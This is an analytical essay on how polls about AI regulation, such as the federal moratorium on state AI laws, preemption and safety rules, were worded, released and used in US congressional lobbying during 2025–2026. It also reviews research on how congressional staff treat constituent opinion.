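The Blue Rose Research experiment is weaker evidence for groups concerned with catastrophic risk. The example message the firm published warns of mass unemployment, then promises guaranteed jobs, health care and housing, paid for by the companies and billionaires that profit from AI. Voters may have responded to the promises rather than to the subject of AI. A message about safety testing or superintelligence would need to be tested separately.

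### Polling the places where seats change hands

Pollsters can also get a legislator's attention by interviewing voters in competitive seats, where a small shift can decide who wins. In January 2026, the AI Policy Institute ran a pooled survey of 2,830 likely voters in ten competitive House districts, including Iowa's 3rd, Pennsylvania's 7th and New York's 17th. In February, it interviewed another 3,969 in eight states with competitive Senate races, including Maine, Georgia and Michigan.

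In both surveys in AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), 81% of respondents preferred regulatory guardrails on AI, while 8% in the House districts and 6% in the Senate states preferred no regulation. In the Senate states, 55% were more concerned about AI's risks and 19% were more excited about its growth.

This partly answers the objection, because a member in a close race can't dismiss the findings as the opinions of voters in safe seats elsewhere. But the institute's announcement gives no figures for how many people would change their vote over AI or how they ranked it against other issues. The Navigator Research survey of battleground districts four months later suggests an answer. In that survey, 81% wanted guardrails, but only 1% thought AI should be the top priority for Congress. The two surveys used different lists of districts, but both interviewed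 likely voters in competitive ones.

Pooling the districts also limits what the institute can tell any one member. It reported a margin of error of 2.4 points for the whole House survey. For a single district, with a tenth of the interviews, the margin would be about 7.6 points (2.4 × √10). That margin is small enough to show that most people in a district want guardrails, but far too wide to show whether backing preemption would reduce support for its member by 2 or 3 points.

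A sponsor could learn more from the same interviews by changing the order and adding questions. The pollster would ask whom people planned to vote for and which issues mattered most to them before mentioning AI, then run the experiment on candidates. Asking about AI first would make it seem more important than it is.

### The November 2026 midterms

A few days before the midterms, Mousicos suggested that fear of AI could influence the results, citing Bryson Gillette's September poll. Most voters in the poll opposed building superintelligent AI, and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it, but neither finding measures how important the issue is to voters.

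The Republicans lost, but surveys of voters point to other causes. The Associated Press interviewed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states (PBS News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). About four in ten named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*, 2026), which leaves about three in ten for all other issues combined. *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (PBS News, 2026) describes most voters as exhausted and exasperated by Trump. A month earlier, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) had found that 44% of registered voters saw their vote as one against him.

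The strongest evidence for AI as a voting issue concerns data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI data centres a major factor. Large majorities, nationally and in every Senate battleground, opposed having one built in their community.

"More than half" and Gallup's 1% come from different questions. Voters can call any number of issues a major factor, so many may choose an issue that few would name as the most important. For example, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reported in October that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote, about twice the share who named it as the top issue in November. CBS News itself noted that data centres were not the most important issue.

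It also reported that most opponents of data centres backed Democrats, and concluded that the opposition had helped Democratic candidates. That may be true, but Democrats won the election, so most members of almost any very large group will have voted for them. In Ohio, where data centres were a campaign issue, voters who opposed local construction favoured Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who took Jon Husted's Senate seat. Brown also led among independents and people who rated the economy badly, according to CBS News (2026), so the exit poll can't show how many people voted for him because of data centres.

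Most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, which would reassure a Republican office. Data centres are also a very different issue from safety rules, since people can object to the noise or the effect on their electricity bills without having any view on superintelligence.

The midterms were a weak test of whether voters would act on their opinions about preemption, because no vote in Congress in 2025 had clearly shown which members supported it and which opposed it. Even a voter who cared only about preemption would have struggled to tell from the voting record which candidates to oppose.

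## Releasing the results and using them in meetings with Congress

Few voters were likely to base their vote on AI, so a poll could influence Congress only if lawmakers or their staff saw it and had a use for it. Poll sponsors offered results to reporters, timed press releases to votes, and collected other groups' polls in memos. Witnesses at hearings and citizens visiting congressional offices then repeated the figures, usually in shortened form and sometimes incorrectly.

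### Release dates and the legislative calendar

| Release, 2025 | Sponsor | Stage in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May | Common Sense Media | A week after the House passed the moratorium, with the Senate about to take it up |
| 25 June | Institute for Family Studies | Six days before the Senate vote |
| 6 October | Demand Progress | Cruz's SANDBOX Act was in committee |
| 22 October | Future of Life Institute | No vote on superintelligence was due |
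| 21 November | Institute for Family Studies | Four days after Scalise raised preemption in the defence bill |
| 5 December | Demand Progress | Three days after Scalise gave up on the defence bill |

Echelon Insights finished interviewing for Common Sense Media on 22 May, the day the House passed the budget bill, so the results could help only in the Senate. In the group's release, its chief executive, James Steyer, gave senators three reasons to remove the moratorium. He said that it was not a budget matter and that it put no federal protections in place of the state laws, and he cited the poll as the third reason.

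Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies each took a week to publish a poll after the interviews ended, and Demand Progress took ten days for its second poll. That is slow compared with the attempt to put preemption in the defence bill, which lasted 15 days. Demand Progress started interviewing a week into that attempt, so even if it had published a week after the interviews ended, the results would have come out on 2 December, the day Scalise conceded.

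The Institute for Family Studies was faster because it had asked nearly the same question in June. It was able to publish *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) in the same week that Scalise spoke. A sponsor who expects a proposal to return should write the questions and book the pollster in advance.

The Future of Life Institute had no upcoming vote in Congress to influence, so it released its survey with a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The signatories included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, which guaranteed press coverage. Nolan (2025) reported the statement and the survey together in the Fortune article *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* and wrote that the public generally agreed with the signatories. The survey thus reached far more people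 than it would have alone, but the article also repeated the institute's misleading description of the 5% as supporters of "unregulated development".

The Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll* (2026) found that strong majorities of both Republican and Democratic voters in Utah supported the right of states to regulate AI. Utah's members of Congress could no longer object that the figures described voters elsewhere.

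### News stories and polling memos

A news story makes a sponsor's poll easier to cite, because people can point to a news outlet instead of a campaign group. The AI Policy Institute had used news coverage this way when it gave results to TIME before anyone else. Mashable covered Common Sense Media's poll on the day of its release, in a story that Creative Collaboration's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act contains a very unpopular AI provision* (2025) reposts. The reporter gave the 59% figure before any of the larger ones and included the industry's argument about a patchwork of state laws. The reporter also mentioned that Common Sense Media was backing two California bills on AI companions, a fact the group's own release had left out.

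During the fight over the defence bill, Public Citizen gathered polls from many sources into a memo to use against preemption. A memo like this can show that a finding doesn't depend on one pollster or one wording. In the introduction, Public Citizen claimed "dozens of polls conducted over the past decade", but the memo lists 16, the oldest from December 2021. Five came from the AI Policy Institute and appear in the same format as polls by Pew and Gallup, with no indication that the institute campaigns on the issue.

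Only one of the memo's 16 polls, Common Sense Media's, asked about preemption. The memo left out the Institute for Family Studies' June poll, which asked a plainer question, had a conservative sponsor, and would have been more useful in a Republican office. The 2026 edition, *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It*, added the institute's November poll.

Figures in the PDF of that edition can also be hard to check. For three of the polls, Public Citizen linked to a TIME article, a Mashable article and a copy of a press release, so an aide who wanted the exact questions would have had to look elsewhere.

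Demand Progress's October release was a shorter version of the same thing. Along with its own results, it quoted the Institute for Family Studies, Gallup and a Pew finding that 61% of Americans wanted more control over how AI was used in their lives. The Pew finding isn't about legislation, and someone who wants more control over AI in their own life could be satisfied with better settings in the products they use.

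### "97% of Americans agree AI needs rules"

Most citizens who lobby Congress have no poll of their own, so they rely on published ones. For example, *Congressional Briefing Printouts* (Torres, 2026) contains two documents that Alon Torres prepared for meetings with congressional offices. Both draw on material from ControlAI and PauseAI, which campaign to stop or pause the development of the most powerful AI. The lobbyist leaves the four-page *AI Safety Briefing* with staff and keeps the one-page *Meeting Cheat Sheet* to use during the meeting.

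The cheat sheet divides a 30-minute meeting into five parts: two minutes for introductions, five on who is worried about AI, seven on the main ideas, eight on solutions, and eight for questions and requests. Polls take up very little of this time. Torres advises opening with the scientists and executives who have warned about AI, and public support comes up only as one point among the solutions. The list of "key stats to drop" has a single survey finding, "97% of Americans agree AI needs rules", which also opens the last paragraph of the briefing.

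The number comes from Gallup's 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, reported that 97% agreed AI safety and security should be subject to rules and regulations. They added in the same sentence that people disagreed about who should make the rules:

| Who should make the rules | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| The US government | 54% |
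| AI companies together | 53% |
| Each company for itself | 16% |

These figures add up to 123%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one answer. The 97% may be everyone who chose at least one answer. If so, it includes people who want AI companies to write their own rules and want Congress to stay out.

The shortened version therefore omits the figure that matters most to a congressional office, the 54% on whether the *government* should act. Vigers and Lall also noted that the survey had not explored which rules people wanted to maintain. The 97% is therefore not evidence of public support for the measures Torres asks offices to back, including a ban on superintelligence enforced by national-security agencies and an international treaty.

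In the same Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release, while 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted each company to. For a lobbyist asking Congress to require independent testing, the 72% figure is better to quote than the 97% because it measures support for independent testing specifically.

The briefing for staff has three more survey figures, and two of them also lost something when Torres shortened them:

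- **80%** support safety rules even if AI develops more slowly. This is close to Gallup's finding, though Gallup asked about *maintaining* rules.
- **73%** support mandatory government approval before deployment. The AI Policy Institute had asked about a package that also included safety measures and security standards, so some respondents may have liked those more than the approval.
- **64%** say superhuman AI should not be developed until proven safe. This is the Future of Life Institute's combined figure, which includes the 30% who never want it developed.

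Torres puts "64% support" on the cheat sheet directly under the request for national-security agencies to prohibit superintelligence. But the 64% were answering a question about whether and when to develop superintelligence, not who should stop it. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, international bodies were among respondents' top choices for who should determine how advanced AI develops.

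The briefing puts all four figures under the heading "Americans agree across party lines" but gives no results for either party. A Republican aide will want the Republican number, and Gallup had one for the 80% question. A more careful version would read: "80% of adults, including 79% of Republicans, want the government to maintain AI safety rules even if development slows. 54% want the government to make rules for AI companies (Gallup, 2025)." This version is one line longer and would hold up if a sceptical aide checked it.

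BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated* reported that Senator Bernie Sanders also quoted the 97% figure in 2026 when he urged Congress to regulate AI. He had already introduced a bill for a moratorium on AI data centres that March, so the survey did not prompt his interest in the issue.

### Which lawmakers cited the polls in 2025

Six days after Common Sense Media released its poll, a witness at a House subcommittee hearing got the main figure wrong. Asad Ramzanali, a former congressional aide now at Vanderbilt University, wrote in *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2025) for the 4 June hearing that "eight out of ten voters opposed this measure". His footnote cites Common Sense Media's press release, which gives the figure as 59%.

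He had probably used the 81% who agreed that states shouldn't have to "sit on the sidelines" for a decade. The release made this mistake easy because it listed the 81% first, under a heading about voters not wanting the bill to preempt state efforts, and the 59% two items later. A sponsor can prevent this by putting the answer to the plainest question first. The witness also didn't need the higher figure, since 59% is a majority and nobody could have used it to embarrass him.

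Members of Congress cited the polls less than the sponsors might have hoped. At the same hearing, Doris Matsui of California, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, called the moratorium "misguided and dangerous" in her opening statement without mentioning a poll. The hearing record, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI in the Everyday* (2025), lists submitted documents that include letters from state attorneys general and state legislatures and a statement from Common Sense Media. None of the titles refers to a poll.

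The day before, a Democratic senator had attacked the moratorium in a Senate floor speech, *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), which the Congressional Record attributes to Jeff Merkley of Oregon. The senator cited letters from 260 state lawmakers and 40 attorneys general and promised to challenge the provision under the Senate's budget rules. The speech did not use Common Sense Media's poll, which was five days old.

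In September, a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on state AI laws. Hank Johnson of Georgia, its senior Democrat, submitted the Republican governors' letter against the moratorium, which shows he thought it would carry weight with Republicans. The list of submitted material in the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025) contains letters, articles and speeches but no poll.

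Preemption came up again in November, and more letters followed. In one, Markey and Warren (2025), two Democratic senators from Massachusetts, asked their Democratic colleagues to oppose any defence bill that included it. They cited opposition from governors, attorneys general, state lawmakers and advocates, but no survey.

The clearest use of a poll by members of Congress came six days later, in a letter from about 80 House Democrats to the leaders of both chambers. Matsui (2025) and her colleagues wrote that "The American people reject" preemption, citing Gallup's finding that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security. Gallup had not asked about preemption, and a respondent could want safety rules but prefer federal ones. The Institute for Family Studies had published a poll that did ask about preemption five days before the letter, and 57% were opposed.

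The House Democrats may not have known about that poll, or they may have preferred Gallup's reputation and larger number. Gallup's survey is a safer source than one from a group that had taken a side, but its question is much less closely related to the bill. They could have quoted both. They also left out that the 80% held their view "even if" AI developed more slowly, which was the strongest part of the finding.

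Matsui had opposed the moratorium since at least June, so the poll gave her an argument for a position she already held. This fits a well-known theory of lobbying that cainhillier describes in *You (Probably) Don’t Know How Pressure Politics Work*. Hall and Deardorff proposed in 2006 that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by doing work that the legislators' staff would otherwise have to do. Providing a ready-made statistic is a small example of such work.

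Members of Congress who spoke or wrote publicly usually cited evidence other than polls, even when they were looking for signs of bipartisan support. Public documents can't rule out that polls persuaded someone, because a Republican who privately read one and decided to oppose the party's leaders would have had little reason to announce it.

### What defeated the moratorium

Advocates can reasonably argue that their polls helped bring about the 99–1 vote. Two surveys from different sponsors, both public before the vote, found more opposition than support for the moratorium among Republicans or Trump voters. These results could have reassured Republican senators who already disliked the moratorium. But TechNet had published a poll in June in which 71% preferred a single national policy, so senators who supported the moratorium could also cite a majority.

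The vote matched public opinion, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. In April, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had found that 58% of Americans, including 54% of Republicans, wanted strict AI regulation. In *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, they left the cause open, writing that lawmakers were aligned with the public "whatever motivated" them.

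Much of the opposition predated the polls. State attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders on 16 May, before Echelon Insights began its interviews, and Common Sense Media had assembled its coalition of 77 groups before it released its poll results. The 17 Republican governors wrote on 27 June, two days after the Institute for Family Studies published its poll. They could have seen it, but governors already had an obvious reason to oppose a ban on enforcing state laws.

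Marsha Blackburn's behaviour is the best test of the polls' influence, because she changed her position in public and the moratorium was defeated when she did. By 18 June she was campaigning against it with the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. On 29 June she agreed to a compromise with Cruz. Both polls were public by then, so they had not stopped her from making a deal. She abandoned the compromise the next day, and by that evening she was a lead sponsor of the amendment to remove the moratorium, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025).

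The proposal's text and the reaction to it had changed overnight. Neither poll had asked about a five-year pause with exemptions. But Cantwell's staff collected advocacy groups' objections to the new wording in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards, warned that the exemptions would not cover laws that placed a "disproportionate burden" on AI. It argued that even the ELVIS Act, Tennessee's law against AI imitations of people's voices and likenesses, could be at risk.

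Common Sense Media objected that the two senators had written the new text without its input, and said the text would undo states' progress on protecting children. Blackburn had bargained to protect children and musicians, so an argument that the deal failed to protect them in her own state was probably much harder for her to ignore than a national survey. Common Sense Media, which had also paid for a survey, was among those making this argument, and it may have contributed more to the result through its analysis of the text than through its poll.

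The winners gave similar explanations. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell's account, credits governors, attorneys general and organisations from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. It mentions no poll. Politicians' accounts of their own victories are not very reliable, but they usually claim public support when they can, so the omission may mean that polls played little part.

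The fight over the defence bill followed much the same course. Demand Progress organised a coalition letter on 19 November, more than two weeks before it published its own poll (*Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA*, 2025). The following week, over 290 state lawmakers wrote to Congress (MacKenzie, *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*). So did a bipartisan group of attorneys general, who warned about scams and about chatbots that endangered mental health (JURIST, *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation*, 2025).

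Republicans were also divided, which mattered more than Democratic opposition because Republican leaders were deciding what to put in the bill. The Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025) names Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas among the opponents. It also quotes Senator Josh Hawley at length on his objections to preemption, which concerned deepfake pornography, children's safety online and the right of states to make their own laws.

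The Institute for Family Studies came close to conceding that its polls had limited influence when it asked in its November article why Congress and the White House kept pushing preemption despite "being already aware" of how unpopular it was. One likely reason is that the issue was a low priority for voters. Party leaders can ignore an opinion poll more easily than they can ignore a governor of their own party.

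### Defending existing law and winning new law

Both victories in 2025 kept existing state laws in force, which suggests that polls might be more useful for defending a law than for passing one. Defenders only have to persuade enough members of Congress to leave the law in place, and a poll can reassure those members that voters won't mind. Passing a new law requires a majority to agree on a text, and people who all want "regulation" may want different versions of it.

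The usual evidence for this is a lobbying study by the political scientist Christine Mahoney. cainhillier reports that in her study, 81% of American advocates defending the status quo had at least some success, compared with 41% of those seeking change. The 40-point gap is probably too large to be chance, even with only 65 American cases. But the advocates were reporting their own success, and those seeking change may be asking for more.

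Mahoney's figures also cover lobbying in general. They don't compare campaigns that used polls with those that didn't, so they can't show that a poll helps one side more than the other. Defenders of the status quo would have an advantage even without polls, because a bill has to get through subcommittee, committee and the floor of both chambers to become law, and it can fail at any of these stages.

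Mahoney also found that the share of advocates who fully achieved their goals fell from 40% on issues with no press coverage to zero on issues with more than 50 stories. Coverage may not be the cause, since controversial issues attract reporters and are harder to win anyway. But the finding gives sponsors reason to doubt that getting a poll into the news is a success in itself.

The 2025 polls support the idea that the status quo matters more than the size of a majority. Between 55% and 59% of voters opposed preemption in the sponsors' plainer questions, and preemption failed twice. A larger majority, around 80%, wanted safety rules in the Gallup and Demand Progress surveys, but Congress passed none. When the groups ask for federal safety testing, they are seeking to change the status quo, and the AI companies have the easier task of persuading Congress to do nothing.

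## How congressional staff treat polls

A poll can affect a vote without appearing in a speech or a letter if a senior aide reads it and mentions it to the member. The best evidence on whether aides do this is *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, by Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and two other political scientists. They surveyed 101 senior aides from 91 offices in August 2016 and interviewed 18 senior aides in 2017 about how they find out what constituents think, and concluded that offices tend not to use polls on policy.

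Congressional aides told researchers in interviews that they rarely polled constituents about particular issues or used national surveys to estimate their opinions. A few offices ran an occasional poll. One chief of staff thought a representative survey of the constituency would be ideal but said the office lacked the resources.

Congressional offices mostly count messages rather than rely on polls. Aides log calls, letters and emails in a database by subject and position, and often add them up before a vote. On most bills they hear almost nothing, so they ask organisations with a stake in the outcome for their views, a practice that Henderson and colleagues call "provoked petitioning". A group that an aide already trusts may therefore get a chance to present its poll when the aide calls, while a group the aide has never heard of has to compete with everyone else who wants a meeting.

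### National and local opinion

In the 2016 survey, aides rated how important various considerations were when they advised the member on policy.

| Share calling it very or extremely important | Democratic aides | Republican aides |
|---|---|---|
| Public opinion in the member's constituency | 76% | 86% |
| Public opinion in the whole country | 20% | 33% |

Republican aides seem to care more about national opinion than Democratic aides do, but the 13-point difference could be due to chance. The sample had only about 55 Democrats and 46 Republicans, so the margin of error on the difference is about 17 points. In both parties, the gap between aides' interest in local opinion and their interest in national opinion is more than 50 points, which is too large to be due to chance.

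The main sponsors' AI polls in 2025 were all national, and at least two-thirds of aides in either party didn't consider national opinion very important. Aides might still pay attention to these polls. The 20% and 33% who considered national opinion very important don't include aides who rated it "moderately important", and a national result may be the best available guide to a district that nobody has polled. For example, more Trump voters nationally opposed the moratorium than supported it, so a Republican aide could reasonably guess that the member's own voters were not strongly in favour.

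Sponsors can also estimate local opinion from a national survey with multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP). An analyst models how answers vary with traits such as age, education and state, then applies the model to the mix of people who live in each district. If 60% of graduates and 50% of everyone else support a law, estimated support would be 53% in a district where 30% of people are graduates and 55% in one where half are.

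MRP works best with a very large survey. Political scientists often apply it to a survey with about 50,000 respondents, while most of the AI polls had around 2,000. It can also miss unusual features of a district that the model doesn't include. An aide may find a modelled figure less convincing than a poll of the district.

Constituents' opinions matter less when a vote follows party lines. Some aides interviewed said the "vast majority of votes" were "no-brainers", because the party's position or the member's record settled them. Preemption was harder to settle this way in 2025 because Republican leaders wanted it but many Republican governors and some senators did not. Staff in Republican offices may therefore have had more use for evidence of their voters' opinions than they would on a tax bill.

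These findings have several weaknesses. Only 9.6% of the aides who received the survey answered it, and some offices forbid staff to take part in surveys. Those who answered were similar to other senior aides in most measurable ways, but Democrats were overrepresented and respondents may have been unusually interested in research. The interviews were mostly with House staff, and the Republicans among them worked for members more conservative than their party's average. All of the data predate ChatGPT and most of Trump's time in office.

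Aides also had a reason to give flattering answers, because few people in a democracy would say that constituents don't matter. They ranked constituents' opinions first among 12 considerations and worries about primary opponents last. Some may have had no serious primary opponent to worry about, but the percentages are still better evidence of what aides think they should consider than of what changes their advice.

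Older evidence is consistent with this preference for other sources over polls. In interviews for the Pew Research Center's *Trust in Government Study* in 1997 and early 1998, 81 members of Congress named their main sources of information about public opinion. They could name more than one, and 59% named personal contacts, 36% phone calls and mail, 31% the media, and 24% polls.

Members paid more attention to polls about politicians. Pew Research Center noted that as many as 80% of the officials it interviewed, who included members of Congress, presidential appointees and senior civil servants, could recall President Clinton's approval rating fairly accurately. They may have followed it because, unlike a poll on an obscure policy, it affected their own political prospects.

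Only 31% of members thought Americans knew enough to form wise opinions about the issues Congress faced, and 47% thought they didn't. An aide with the same doubts today could cite the AI polls, in which a quarter of voters had no opinion on the moratorium and many people backed contradictory policies. A sponsor can partly answer these doubts by citing the University of Maryland survey, whose respondents read arguments from both sides before they decided.

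### How well staff estimate local opinion

A poll would add little if aides already knew what their constituents thought. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) used the same 2016 survey to test whether they did. They asked aides what percentage of people in the member's district or state would agree with each of five policy statements, then compared the guesses with MRP estimates.

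| Policy | Estimated support across constituencies | Aides' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks on gun sales | 73% to 95% | 91% of aides guessed too low |
| Limits on carbon dioxide emissions | 50% to 82% | 78% guessed too low |
| Repeal of the Affordable Care Act | 39% to 69% | All Democratic aides guessed too low, nearly all Republican aides too high |
| Higher minimum wage | 57% to 90% | Nearly all Republican aides guessed too low |
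| Infrastructure spending | 72% to 86% | Nearly all Republican aides guessed too low |

Aides' guesses about support were often far off. They ranged from near 0% to near 100%, although actual support was estimated to be at least 39% for every policy. Experience in Congress made no difference to accuracy, and close elections made very little difference. On background checks, aides who expected their member to win by only 2 points were still off by about 43 points.

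Aides tended to assume that constituents shared their own views. Those who supported a policy gave higher estimates of public support than those who opposed it, and the gap ranged from 17 points for infrastructure to 36 for gun background checks. Aides may therefore overestimate how many voters agree with them on AI, whether they want Congress to override state AI laws or want strict rules for AI companies.

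The aides' guesses may have been better than Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues concluded. They treated survey estimates as constituents' real opinions, but people can tell a pollster they support a policy and still vote against it. In November 2016, three months after the survey, Maine voters narrowly rejected background checks on private gun sales, and Nevada voters narrowly approved them. An aide in either state who guessed 55% support would have been far from the survey estimate but close to the election result.

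With AI, too, if a sponsor reports 80% support for safety rules and an aide guesses 55%, the aide may be badly informed or may be allowing for how support will change once opponents start to advertise. But such allowances can't explain all of the aides' errors. Democratic and Republican aides misjudged support for repealing the Affordable Care Act in opposite directions, each in their own party's favor.

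Contact with interest groups may explain some of the mistakes. Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and liberal membership groups gave less accurate estimates. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate a group's business ties from its ideology. The public also took the liberal side on most of the policies chosen, so anyone who believed liberal groups would usually have guessed better. The result might be reversed on policies where most voters take the conservative side.

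They also tried to measure the influence of donor groups with a list experiment, which lets people admit to something embarrassing without saying so directly. Half the aides saw a list of four kinds of people, such as a business representative or an aide from the other party, and reported *how many* had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The other half saw the same list plus "a group that provided campaign contributions to my Member". The average was 2.84 in the first half and 3.30 in the second, which implies that about 45% of aides had changed their thinking after talking to a donor group.

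The estimate has a standard error of 27 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from below zero to about 98%, so the experiment gives almost no idea of how common this was. A new perspective may also have had nothing to do with the money.

No one appears to have done a comparable study of how staff estimate their constituents' views on AI. If staff misjudge opinion on AI as badly as they misjudged opinion on guns and carbon dioxide, many offices would learn something new from a good district poll. The poll's sponsor could begin a meeting by asking the aide to guess the result.

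### Experiments that gave legislators polling data

Aides who don't look for polls may still respond to one they are given. Political scientists have tested this by giving polling data to some legislators and not others.

*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (Butler and Nickerson, 2011) reports the best-known experiment. Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special legislative session in the summer of 2008, then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Legislators who received the results were "much more likely" to vote in line with their constituents' opinion, and because they were chosen at random, the information probably caused the difference.

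Butler and Nickerson's experiment was small, so it could detect only a large effect. New Mexico has 112 legislators, so each of its two groups had at most 56. In a simple comparison of two groups that size, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points when votes are evenly split. Small experiments that find an effect tend to exaggerate it, so the true effect may be smaller than the one they reported.

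Legislators sharing the survey results could bias the result the other way. If a legislator who got the survey results passed them to a colleague who didn't, both might vote differently, and comparing the two halves would understate the effect. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the votes on the assumption that legislators with similar politics were more likely to share information. He concluded that the total effect was about twice as large as Butler and Nickerson had reported.

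Coppock withdrew that conclusion in a 2016 correction because a coding error had made all the legislators look equally close to one another politically. With the error fixed, there was not enough evidence to conclude that second-hand information had changed anyone's vote. The correction does not affect the original comparison, but advocates should not quote the doubled effect.

Kalla and Porter ran two field experiments for *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2020). They invited 2,346 sitting legislators to look at an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions, based on a large national survey from 2016. Only 11% opened it, despite repeated efforts to reach them, and those who did were no better afterwards at estimating what their constituents thought. Henderson and colleagues cite this work as evidence that staff are not interested in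 polling results even when they can get them.

Because only 11% of the invited legislators opened the dashboard, any effect on the whole group would be hard to detect. If everyone who opened it had become 10 points more accurate, the group's average would have improved by only 1.1 points. There is therefore stronger evidence that few legislators looked than that looking made no difference.

The two sets of results can both be right because the legislators were in very different situations. In New Mexico, they had come to a special session to decide on the same proposals that the survey covered, and they could see the results without logging in. Kalla and Porter offered general information about many issues, not timed to a particular decision, and legislators had to make an effort to get it. Kalla and Porter also measured what legislators believed, while Butler and Nickerson measured votes.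 A legislator might well vote with a district majority but be unable to recall its size a few months later.

Neither study focused on Congress. New Mexico's legislators are unpaid and have few staff, so they probably started with less information than a member of Congress has, and many had less to fear from national party leaders. Kalla and Porter invited over four times as many people as there are members of Congress, so most of their legislators must have served at the state level.

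New Mexico is still the most useful model for a sponsor. The closest equivalent in 2025 would have been to poll voters on the revised moratorium in June in the states of undecided Republican senators, and to give each office its own state's results in the days before the vote. No sponsor is known to have done this.

District-level polling might not have cost advocates much more than the polls they paid for. If the New Mexico interviews were spread evenly over the 70 state House districts, each district had about 150, which gives a margin of error of 8 points. The AI Policy Institute had nearly twice as many interviews in each of the ten competitive districts it pooled in early 2026. A separate one-page summary for each district might have been more useful to those ten offices than the pooled results, even with wide margins of error.

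### The sponsor's name

No published experiment appears to have tested whether congressional staff respond differently to the same poll when it carries a different sponsor's name. Such a test would be hard to do well. The 2016 survey could have provided about 50 aides for each version, enough to distinguish only a difference of roughly 20 points from chance. The evidence on sponsors and credibility therefore comes from observers' accounts and surveys about trust in general.

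Lawmakers expect a lobbyist's evidence to favour the lobbyist's client. In *From Hootie to Harry (and Louise)*, Loomis (2003), a political scientist at the University of Kansas, argued that selected polling can still be valuable to lawmakers because it supports a position they may want to take and helps them explain it. Loomis also warned groups that an office might discount a poll they had paid for. The office's response can depend on what it wants from the poll, since a member looking for a reason to oppose preemption needs a figure to quote, while an undecided member needs to know whether the figure is right.

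Loomis thought precise figures for particular places were the most persuasive. A group might care little about overall opinion if it had results for the ten districts or five states where lawmakers were undecided. He also thought members most wanted to know whether a vote would make constituents more or less likely to support them. He may well be right about that, but asking constituents this question in a poll is a poor way to find out.

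A well-known polling firm can make a slanted survey look respectable. Loomis described a February 2003 poll by Zogby for the American Road and Transportation Builders Association, whose members profit from road spending. Respondents answered 20 questions that linked roads to national security and the economy, then said whether they would support a two-cent rise in petrol tax to pay for transport. The rise won support by 64% to 34%. Loomis believed that polls like this gave their sponsors seemingly neutral data that nudged policymakers towards the sponsors' position, but he did not measure the effect.

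A poll can circulate in Congress even when its sponsor is openly named. Roll Call's *Pollsters* (2007) described a survey of 800 older people about proposed cuts to Medicare Advantage, a form of private health cover that the government subsidises. The insurer United Health, which stood to lose from the cuts, had commissioned the survey, and the results circulated widely in Congress with its name attached. But staff may pass on a poll because it is interesting or helps their side, without believing it.

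The pollster in that case, Mellman, also presented polling on Capitol Hill on behalf of a campaign for better fuel efficiency. He told Roll Call that he didn't lobby and that he gave clients and lawmakers an accurate analysis of the data. Bringing the pollster to a briefing lets staff question the person who chose the sample, but it does less to reassure them about the choice of questions.

Surveys show that congressional staff trust many organisations with an obvious interest in policy. Morning Consult and the Public Affairs Council, a professional association for lobbyists and others who deal with government, surveyed 173 congressional and federal employees online. According to The Social Media Monthly's *Congressional Staff Love To Tweet, But Wary Of Social Media*, eight in ten called trade associations trusted sources of political information, and 79% said the same of think tanks.

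That result favors the people who commissioned it, many of whom work for trade associations. The sample also mixed congressional aides with federal agency employees, who have different jobs. And an aide can trust a trade association to explain how a bill would affect its industry without trusting its polls.

*Credibility on Capitol Hill* (GW Today, 2012) is more reassuring. It reported that George Washington University researchers had concluded that credible information was more likely than campaign donations to win staff's attention. Aides would probably say this whether or not it was true. The list experiment's estimate suggests the opposite, but it is too imprecise to be conclusive.

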